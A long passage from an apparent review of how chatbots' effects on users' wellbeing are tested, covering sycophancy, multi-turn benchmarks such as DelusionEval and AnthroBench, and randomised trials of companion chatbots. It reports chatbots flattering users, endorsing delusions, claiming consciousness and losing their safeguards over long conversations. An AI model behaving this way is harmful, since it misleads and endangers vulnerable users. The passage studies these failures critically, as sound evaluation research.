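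Public use exposed the most obvious flattery within days, but it was less effective at exposing a milder form. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how common such crises are or whether the chatbot caused them, but they suggest that the absence of a public outcry is weak evidence of safety, because a person in crisis may not complain about a chatbot that agrees with them.

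### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged a different weakness in August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations than in short ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

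OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens or how long a conversation has to be before it does, so we can't estimate the risk from its statement. But the admission is fairly credible, because OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to play the problem down. The failure is emergent, so a long enough test could find it. OpenAI also said it was researching how to keep safeguards working across separate conversations, so that the model would respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another.

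In October 2025, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's claim that its updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

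In 2026 OpenAI reported further gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, including a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. The same work also tested summaries of safety-relevant context. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI itself. The company still described recognising risks that become clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

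## Can longer tests and simulated users close the gap?

If safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, testers need to use long conversations. Many use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person. Others write or collect a conversation beforehand, give it to the model under test and see how it replies. Both approaches find failures that a single-turn test would miss. It is much less clear how well the results apply to real people.

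### How a simulated conversation works

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test of how often chatbots behave as if they were human. It covers 14 behaviours, such as building a relationship with the user and claiming to have feelings, a body or a personal history. These behaviours matter because people who see a chatbot as human-like may trust it too much or become attached to it.

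The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot most liked doing as a child. They then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite each question for eight scenarios, two each from friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. In one version, the childhood question came from a burnt-out user who missed the days when everything felt easier.

Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user. Its instructions described the scenario, how its messages should sound, and the user's harmless intent. It sent the opening question and responded to each reply until the conversation had five turns. The 960 opening questions led to 4,800 replies from each model tested.

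Three grading models from three companies then judged whether each reply showed each behaviour, except for first-person pronouns, which a program counted. Every grader judged every reply three times, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three graders found it. The graders agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

The four models, all from 2024, behaved similarly. They often tried to build a relationship with the user, especially in the friendship and life coaching scenarios. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first turn, which the researchers take as evidence that multi-turn tests are necessary.

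That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 10% of its replies, regardless of turn. The chance of seeing it in the first reply is 10%, and the chance of seeing it at least once in five replies is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. About three quarters of first appearances in those five replies would then come after the first turn, even though the rate never changed. A longer list of single prompts might also have caught the behaviour.

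The better evidence is that a human-like reply was more likely when the previous reply was also human-like, particularly for the rarer claims about feelings or a body. Even this could be partly due to the topic, since a conversation about loneliness may invite such claims at every turn.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours affect real people. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other few. Participants rated the first version's human-likeness at an average of 4 on a five-point scale, and the second's at 3.25. They also described the first version in more human-like terms.

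This is close to a validated proxy test, because the score for the model's text predicted how people saw the model. But the researchers deliberately made the two versions very different, so the trial doesn't show that a small difference between two ordinary chatbots would matter. Thinking that a chatbot seems human after 15 minutes is also very different from depending on it.

### Where errors enter

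A simulated user may be exaggerated and give much clearer warning signs than a real person would. In Spiral-Bench, a test from 2025, the language model Kimi K2 plays a "seeker", a curious and overeager character who eventually rants about delusional beliefs, according to the blog post *AI Induced Psychosis*. Clearer signs would make the test too easy, because models seem to have more trouble with indirect signs of distress than with open ones.

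*AI Psychosis* (2026) instead gives GPT-5 examples of a real Reddit user's writing and asks it to reply in that person's style, in one to three sentences. This probably produces more natural messages, but a sample of someone's writing is little evidence of what they would do if the chatbot contradicted them.

The scenario can also fix the outcome in advance. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) ties the phases of a delusion to turn numbers. The user starts expressing delusional ideas in turns four to six, and the ideas harden in turns seven to nine. A simulated user who follows such a timetable gets worse however well the model replies. The test can measure how a model responds to a worsening delusion, but not whether a good early reply would have prevented it.

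Errors can accumulate over a conversation because both models base each new message on everything written so far, including any implausible messages from the simulated user. Simulated users may also be too capable and too similar to one another, as they were in Bean and colleagues' medical trial.

A grading model's mistakes matter most when the bad behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the grader catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 16 harmful replies and 49 harmless ones. The reported rate will be 6.5% when the true rate is 2%, and about three quarters of the flagged replies will be false alarms. If the grader makes the same mistakes with every model, the ranking may still be about right. But a grader that favours models from its own company would distort the ranking, so AnthroBench used graders from three companies.

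Comparing the grader's judgments with people's can reveal these errors if the people know what to look for. Almost anyone can recognize a chatbot's claim to have a body, but it may take a clinician to recognize that a reply encourages the early stages of mania.

### One conversation, five models

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of these problems by having a researcher play the user and people grade the replies. The researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with an early version of GPT-5. Lee's story drew on published cases and discussions with psychiatrists. Over 116 turns, he became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. The chatbot took on a name, claimed to be developing consciousness and helped him keep a log of evidence.

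The researchers then gave this conversation to five other models, as if each had written the chatbot's half, and added a new message from Lee. In one message he proposed stopping his medication, and in another hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Each model answered 12 such messages with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. Three people who rated the same replies agreed well.

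More context made some models worse and others better. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no context, and its score did not change significantly with more.

GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score instead fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score also rose, from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 after the full conversation. With more of the conversation in context, these two models seem to have treated Lee's earlier messages as signs of illness. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as confirming that accumulated context alone leads to delusional replies, but the study also found that it can make replies safer.

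A test without context would therefore have underestimated the danger of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro and overestimated it for the two safer models. A long test also needs to examine how a model tries to help. Gemini 3 Pro often discouraged Lee from acting on his delusion but argued from within it. For example, it urged him to stay on his medication, saying this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. A grader looking only for dangerous advice might have passed that reply.

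The study covers one story by one writer, and the researchers collected only one reply for each combination of model, message and context. They generated five more replies in two cases, and these were mostly consistent with the originals. A larger limitation is that the models were continuing a conversation they might not have produced themselves. Claude apologized to Lee for encouraging him, though the encouragement had come from a different model. A model that would have changed the subject in the third turn had no opportunity to do so. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers from a bad conversation, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to lead someone into one.

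### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaces the invented user with transcripts from 18 people who had reported psychological harm related to their chatbot use. It uses 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long. The model under test receives the transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which a grading model scores. The researchers then discard the reply and return to the original transcript for the next message, so the user always responds to what the original chatbot wrote.

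The grader checks for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings for the user or discouraging self-harm. In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the replies that the researchers scored for delusional behaviour showed it, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for Grok 4.20 with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Every model had a lower rate of delusional behaviour than the original transcripts.

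But the researchers had picked these stretches because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so almost any new reply would tend to look better. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its rate was 50.3%, although some version of GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. Comparing 15.6% with 50.3% is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's progress than comparing it with 86.2%. The selection may not explain the whole drop from 86.2% to 50.3%, because the original chatbots may also have had standing instructions and memories of other conversations that the test leaves out. Moore and colleagues conclude that their test may underestimate how common these behaviours are in some real settings.

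The models rank differently depending on the behaviour measured, which a developer who looked only at an average could miss. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, showed delusional behaviour in about 13% of replies, slightly less than GPT-5.4. But it discouraged harm in 5% of the replies scored for that, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to encourage a personal relationship than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at 27% compared with 13.6%.

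The researchers also lengthened the conversations. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41.1%. The extra messages often contained the same bad behaviour, which a model might copy, so they estimated the effect of length separately. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

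GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when given more context, whereas GPT-5.2 became safer with context in Nicholls and colleagues' test. Context may help a safer model at first, by revealing that the user is unwell, and then gradually weaken its resistance. GPT-5.2 had made its gains by turn 50, and many replies in DelusionEval's shorter version already follow several messages from a troubled user. This explanation is only a guess, because the two tests also used different models and stories. Testing one model at many lengths, on many stories, would help to settle the question.

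DelusionEval's grader is its weakest part. It agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time, and its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was a moderate 0.566. That leaves small differences between models in doubt, but not one as large as 15.6% versus 70%. The grader, GPT-5.1, may also have favoured OpenAI's newer models, which were among the best performers. This is less likely because Nicholls and colleagues' human raters also placed a recent OpenAI model among the safest.

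Eighteen people are too few to represent everyone who might develop a delusion, and some contributed far more material than others. The direction of the main comparisons, between older and newer models and between smaller and larger ones, did not change when the researchers left out any one person. In their summary of the project, Moore and colleagues warn that a good score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

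### What makes such a test sound?

Anthropic has published five criteria for tests of users' wellbeing, alongside a call for grant applications. A test should state what counts as a pass or fail and why it matters. Clinicians and other experts should help design and validate it. It should cover both too little caution and too much. It should reflect how people use chatbots, often in long conversations where the risk grows. Its developers should check its graders against real experts.

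Tests for too much caution are particularly useful. A model that refused to discuss anything strange would do very well on a list of delusional behaviours but be useless to a novelist, or to someone who enjoys arguing about whether the universe is a simulation. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks about losing weight, where advice on diet and exercise is usually reasonable but may be harmful if the user has described a history of disordered eating. A good test would include users with and without that history, and penalize a model that treated them alike.

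DelusionEval only partly meets this criterion. It gives credit for discouraging harm, so a model can't do well in every category by saying nothing. The researchers also counted refusals, which made up 5.4% of replies. But all its users had reported harm, so it can't show how often a model would treat a healthy person's odd idea as an illness.

The criterion about passing and failing is hard to meet. DelusionEval defines each behaviour and the score at which a reply counts as showing it, but nobody knows whether a model that shows delusional behaviour in 15.6% of these replies is safe enough to release. That depends on how often such conversations occur and how much harm each reply does. Similarly, developers who are told to validate their graders still don't know how much agreement is enough. DelusionEval reports a kappa of 0.566 between its grader and people, which a reader could reasonably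 consider too low.

The five criteria also leave two gaps. They require validated graders but not validated simulated users, although an unrealistic simulated user can spoil a test however good the grader is. And they don't require evidence that a better score leads to a better outcome for people. AnthroBench's trial with 1,101 people went further on the second point, but only for people's impressions of a chatbot.

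### Simulating a change in the person

Simulation spares people from dangerous experiments, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that it can also explore risks that have not yet appeared in real use. But they describe several limits, which become more serious as the simulated period gets longer.

Most simulators cover only a few sessions. The longer a simulation runs, the more ways the simulated person's life could go, and the more likely the model playing the user is to produce an unrealistic one. The simulated user has to remain recognizably the same person while changing as people do after a new job or a bereavement, which is hard to achieve with current methods. The model may also fall back on stereotypes from its training data when it is told a user's age, sex or nationality. If it plays every lonely pensioner the same way, running it 10,000 times will make the results look more precise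 without making them more representative.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that simulated users can't reveal new risks that are absent from their training data. This is a little too strong if it includes the behaviour of the model under test, because that model may fail in ways nobody expected even when the simulated user is ordinary. The argument is more convincing when applied to people's reactions. Nicholls and colleagues describe online communities, with participants estimated in the thousands, that treat chatbots' writing about consciousness and spiritual awakening as revelation. A simulator trained before those communities existed would have been unlikely to simulate that reaction.

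In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, the user does change. The user is a set of equations rather than a language model, so the researchers can change one feature of the chatbot and hold everything else constant. They used this to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of simple inaccuracy. A chatbot that invented facts to please the user made her almost certain of a false view more often than one that invented facts at random. When the chatbot invented pleasing facts in every round, she became almost certain of a false view in half of the simulated conversations.

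The simulation also suggests that more sycophancy isn't always more dangerous. Simulated users who had been warned about sycophancy became falsely certain significantly more often with a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds than with an impartial one. From 60% upwards, false certainty became less common because the flattery was easier to notice. Reducing a model's sycophancy from 80% to 40% would therefore improve its benchmark score but, if real people behave similarly, might make it more misleading to wary users. This range is plausible, since Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models. An experiment with people would be needed to find out whether they notice flattery at those levels.

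Longer tests can close much of the gap in what developers know about how a model behaves within a conversation, such as whether it gives in after 50 turns or corrects itself. Developers have learned less from them about behaviour over months. AnthroBench's conversations had five turns, Nicholls and colleagues used a single continuous conversation, and DelusionEval left out chatbots' memory of earlier sessions.

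Running a longer conversation with a simulated user still doesn't show how a real person would change. If a simulated user stops seeing friends after 50 sessions with a warm chatbot, that may be a useful hypothesis, but it comes from what the simulator learned from text about lonely people or from its designers' instructions.

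## What have trials that follow people for days or weeks found?

Researchers have run randomised trials of companion chatbots, flattering models, personalised advice and wellbeing apps, most lasting between five days and six weeks. When researchers assigned people to different versions of a chatbot, the differences in wellbeing were mostly small or undetectable. The more worrying results usually concern people who chose to use a chatbot heavily, and the causes of those results are much harder to establish.

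### How a trial works

In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to a version of a chatbot, ask them to use it for a set time each day, and have them fill out the same questionnaires at intervals. The researchers also save the conversations to check whether the chatbot behaved as intended.

Reports of these trials often include differences between the assigned groups, changes across all participants, and correlations with how much people chose to use the chatbot. Only the differences between groups are good evidence of what the chatbot caused. Everyone's answers may change because exams end or because people get used to the questions, and a correlation with heavy use is as ambiguous as it would be in an observational study.

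### Different versions of a chatbot

The best-known trial is by Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, who first published it in March 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with GPT-4o. The researchers assigned each person one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

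The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper that also analyses ChatGPT logs, explains that they registered their questions in advance. This makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

The first version of the paper described some early benefits of voice over text, which faded among heavy users. The latest version reports no significant effect of either the voice or the kind of conversation on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between conditions. Much of the press coverage was about the first version.

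Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly models sought a relationship with the user, which is closer to the suspected cause of dependence. People talked with these models for four weeks. The differences in tuning had some effect on how attached people became, according to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Some of the models could also draw on earlier conversations. This made no detectable difference to people's social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think that AI in general might be conscious.

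Mitchell and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Ibrahim and colleagues in which people used sycophantic models for three weeks while the researchers tracked how they saw their relationships with others. Akbulut and colleagues report that such exposure made people less satisfied with human company. This is close to what critics of the usual tests have worried about, because the researchers assigned people to sycophantic models and the effect appeared in their lives away from the chatbot. How much it matters depends on the size of the drop, since a trial can reliably detect a change too small for people to notice in themselves.

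In their own trial, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to talk with a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. One group's model had no memory of earlier sessions, another's received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the third's received a written profile of the person that Gemini 3.1 Pro had produced from a long questionnaire.

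Personalisation affected what people shared about themselves and how they responded to advice, and memory and the written portrait had different effects. But how close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Removing a chatbot's memory might therefore do less than a developer hopes to stop people getting attached, at least over the first few days.

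### A chatbot compared with something else

Everyone in these trials had a chatbot, so the results can't show whether people would be better off without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group that didn't use one. It assigned 183 people either to text with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Replika had no significant overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships. But each group had only about 90 people, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

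Other trials found benefits. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks about the user's mood, talks it over and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app for six weeks or to join a waiting list. At the end, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it (*d* = 0.33). Their loneliness had also fallen faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience had grown more. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

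The benefits are less certain than that list suggests. Of 11 measures of mood, social life and general wellbeing, eight improved significantly relative to the waiting list over the six weeks, but all eight p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app did nothing.) Eight out of 11 is far more than the roughly one in 20 that chance alone would produce, but the measures overlap, and someone in a good mood will probably give better answers to most of them. The students also knew whether they had the app, and those who had it may have expected to feel better. Cachia and colleagues, half of whom work for or hold shares in the company that makes Flourish, acknowledge that comparison with a waiting list can't rule this out.

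People with diagnosed problems may also benefit. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to a therapy chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that the chatbot reduced symptoms of all three. Therabot was built for treatment, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of ChatGPT or Replika.

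The result also depends on what the chatbot replaces. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it (*d* = 0.20), and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a harder comparison, run at the University of British Columbia. Students texted with another first-year student, texted with a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or kept a journal. Only those who texted with a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A chatbot may therefore help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone with nothing to do, but it may not help if it replaces texting a classmate.

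### Changes that happen anyway

People often become less lonely during a trial even without a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, loneliness fell gradually over the week in the control group too. Students on the waiting list for Flourish also became less lonely over the semester, probably because they were settling in.

Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial were on average less lonely after four weeks. A commentary, *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), argues that this modest improvement should be the trial's main message. But the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether participants would have improved anyway. The commentary questions claims of harm because they lack a proper comparison, and the same objection applies to the claim of benefit.

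An apparent harm can also show up in the comparison group. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared people who actively used AI for social and emotional purposes with people who used it as they normally would. Withdrawal-related dependence on AI rose by 18% among the active users, and difficulty cutting down on AI rose by 18% in the comparison group. Without the comparison group, the first increase would look like a harm of emotional use. The study measured many aspects of dependence, so a few could have reached statistical significance by chance. The two groups did not differ significantly in social anxiety or in how much they liked spending time with others.

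Akbulut and colleagues' finding about repeated exposure also rests on a change over time that all participants shared, so differences in topic between sessions and growing practice with the questionnaires could have contributed to it. Exposure is still the most likely explanation, because it is hard to think of another reason why someone would feel closer to a chatbot. But five days are a poor guide to how close people would feel after fifty, because the feeling might keep growing or level off once the novelty has gone.

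### People who choose to use chatbots more

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, and *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* argues that distressed people may have talked to the chatbot more. The commentary also calls it implausible that so little conversation would make people lonelier, since participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

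The commentary's example of the problem doesn't quite work, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting loneliness score. In the example, an imaginary participant starts at 32, the highest possible score, uses the chatbot a lot and improves to 22. According to the commentary, his heavy use would look harmful because he is still lonelier than most people at the end. With the adjustment, however, a fall from 32 to 22 would count as doing much better than expected.

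The broader objection still holds, because adjusting for a starting score can't remove every difference between heavy and light users. A single questionnaire is an imprecise measure of how someone is doing. And a participant whose relationship breaks down in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even though the chatbot caused neither the break-up nor the loneliness.

A longer study suggests that loneliness and chatbot use could each lead to the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months without assigning anyone to a condition. People who increased their use of social chatbots tended to become lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots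 more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they later felt. The researchers describe the broader measure as more stable, which slightly favours the view that loneliness comes before chatbot use.

Guingrich and Graziano's more worrying result is also a correlation. People who wanted more social contact tended to see Replika as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships more. The researchers propose that wanting contact makes people see the chatbot as human-like, which in turn makes it affect their social lives. But they controlled only whether people used Replika or played word games, not how human-like people found it, so the experiment can't establish that explanation.

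Their measure of impact also didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Participants rated the effect on their relationships from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers used the distance from 4. Someone who answered 6 because Replika had helped counted the same as someone who answered 2 because it had done harm. The correlation therefore suggests who is most affected, but it can't show whether the effect was harmful.

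An experiment that assigned people different amounts of chatbot use would settle much of this argument. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* recommends such an experiment. For example, researchers could ask some volunteers to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

### Lost skills

Cognitive harm is easier to test in one respect, because researchers can see what people can do once the AI is taken away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) did this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints rather than answers, and others without AI.

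Students with the ordinary version did 48% better than the others on the practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam they took without it. Students with the hint version did 127% better in practice and were not significantly worse in the exam. The harm depended on how the chatbot helped, so a test of whether its answers were correct would not have revealed it. However, these students failed to learn something new, and someone who stops practising a task they already know how to do may be affected differently and much more slowly.

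Kosmyna and colleagues followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay-writing sessions over four months, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). Participants who wrote with a language model remembered fewer quotations from their essays immediately afterwards than those who used a search engine or no tool. EEG recordings also showed weaker brain connectivity while they wrote.

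Each of the three groups had only about 18 people. Only 18 participants in total came back for a further session in which they switched conditions, which was the best opportunity to see whether an effect persisted. The brain recordings are also easy to overinterpret. Someone who lets a model write an essay is doing less work, so their brain should be less active. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the study doesn't establish lasting decline.

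### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For a comparison between two equal groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of *d* = 0.30, about the size of Flourish's effect on positive feelings, needs about 175 people per group. An effect of *d* = 0.10 needs about 1,570. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial around a smallest effect of 0.30. They aimed for 380 people per group because they wanted 90% power and a stricter threshold to allow for testing many outcomes.

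A trial of 1,000 people in two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. If it finds no difference at all, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.12, which makes a moderate or large effect on the average person unlikely.

Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for each person's answers at the start. In Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, with a coefficient of 0.877. If the correlation is about that high, the adjustment reduces the number of people needed by more than three quarters. The null results for loneliness are therefore more informative than the simple formula suggests.

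Averages can still hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a chatbot makes one person in 20 lonelier by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.05 standard deviations, and by the simple sample-size formula a trial would need about 6,300 people per group to detect it. A trial with 500 people per group would probably find no significant effect, even though the chatbot made about 25 of its 500 users much lonelier. Looking separately at people who seem vulnerable can help, but only if researchers know in advance what makes someone vulnerable and recruit enough vulnerable people.

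Rare events are even harder to study. Suppose 0.15% of users would have a mental health crisis during the trial anyway, and the chatbot doubles this to 0.30%. The required number per group is now

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0015 × 0.9985 + 0.0030 × 0.9970] / 0.0015² ≈ 15,700

or more than 31,000 people in total. Adjusting for the starting point would hardly help, because almost nobody is in crisis at the start. With 500 people per group, the researchers would expect 1.5 crises among people with the chatbot and 0.75 among the others. There would be a 22% chance of seeing none at all in the chatbot group. Yet among 100 million users, the same doubling would mean 150,000 more people in crisis.

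Short trials are also poor at detecting slow effects. If an effect grew steadily to *d* = 0.50 over a year, it would be less than 0.04 after four weeks. Detecting it would take more than 10,000 people per group at four weeks, but about 63 per group at the end of the year. Nobody knows whether real effects grow steadily, but if they do, running a small trial for longer may be better than recruiting thousands of people for a month.

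Null results from trials of about 1,000 people are good evidence that using one kind of chatbot rather than another for a few minutes a day doesn't make the average person much lonelier within a month. They are very weak evidence about rare crises, effects on a vulnerable minority, or what happens after a year.

### Who takes part and who leaves

Dropout can bias even a very large trial. In the example above, if the one person in 20 who became much lonelier stopped answering the questionnaires, the remaining people would show no effect. Dropout can also exaggerate an effect. If people who find a warm chatbot annoying drop out, those who remain will look more attached than the average participant would have been.

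Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session, so their results describe people who finished. The 992 participants had five conversations each, for a total of 4,960. Cachia and colleagues analysed everyone they had assigned to the app, regardless of how much they used it. This keeps the comparison between the groups fair, although it can't supply answers that people never gave.

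Taking part can also change how people behave. Mitchell and colleagues point out that participants who know researchers are recording their conversations may talk differently from people who use a chatbot for their own reasons and on their own schedule. Someone who suspects their neighbours of spying on them might not tell a university, or might not volunteer at all.

Payment keeps people in a trial but makes their use less natural. Fang and colleagues paid each participant $100 for completing the study, Guingrich and Graziano paid $110, and Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour. Many participants would presumably have stopped talking to the chatbot sooner without the money, so a trial could overstate how attached ordinary users become. It could also understate harm, because someone who chats for a few minutes to earn a fee is very different from someone who stays up half the night with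 a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. Most of the concern is about people in the second situation, and these trials contain few of them.

The choices people make after the payments stop may be more revealing than their opinions about themselves. Four weeks after their trial, Guingrich and Graziano checked whether people were still using Replika or still playing the word games. They had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. A follow-up like this adds little work to a trial.

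### Exposing people to a suspected harm

A trial that tests whether a chatbot harms people has to expose some of them to the suspected cause. An independent ethics board approved Fang and colleagues' trial, and the participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their data. Akbulut and colleagues explained the purpose of their study to everyone at the end, including people who had left early, and offered to delete their data. These precautions are sensible, but explaining a study afterwards doesn't undo any dependence it has caused. Explaining everything beforehand also has a drawback, because people who know that a trial is about dependence may watch themselves for it.

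Protecting participants can also remove the behaviour that researchers want to study. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions in every condition to prevent this. This was responsible, but it meant the trial tested a model without one of the behaviours that might plausibly cause harm. A commercial chatbot may not have the same correction.

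The most serious suspected harms are the hardest to test in this way. An ethics board is unlikely to let researchers assign people with a history of psychosis to a chatbot that endorses delusions. Trials of products as companies sell them are easier to justify, because anyone with a phone can already use a sycophantic chatbot, and a volunteer whom researchers are monitoring is arguably safer than an ordinary user. This argument is less convincing when researchers deliberately make a model worse, because they would be exposing people to something they might never have encountered.

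A safer trial would recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily and randomly assign half of them to a less sycophantic version or to reminders to take breaks. If the usual version is harming them, those given the change should do better than the rest. The trial would not expose anyone to more of the suspected harm than their existing use does. However, some harm may not reverse within a few weeks, and losing a familiar companion can itself be distressing, as the protests over the retirement of GPT-4o showed. Researchers would need to check on participants during the trial and agree beforehand on criteria for stopping it.

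## What can records of real use show?

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots, so records of ordinary use can include harms that are too dangerous or too rare to study in a trial. But these people choose how much they use chatbots, so the records can show that heavy users are lonely without showing why.

Records also differ in what they contain. Companies hold the conversations but know little about the rest of a user's life. Researchers can ask about that life in surveys, but the answers about chatbot use depend on the user's memory. Some researchers combine conversations with survey answers, and others collect transcripts from people who say a chatbot harmed them. Clinical records may contain no conversations, but they show how a patient fared or how well a doctor performed.

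### Counting signs of trouble in company logs

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used a language model to label more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. That was too many for people to read, and most users would object to people reading them. The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each for one narrow question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five classifiers look for broad themes, including loneliness and dependence. The other 20 look for more specific signs and run only if a related theme is present. The researchers kept only the resulting labels, about 36 million in total, and no person read the text.

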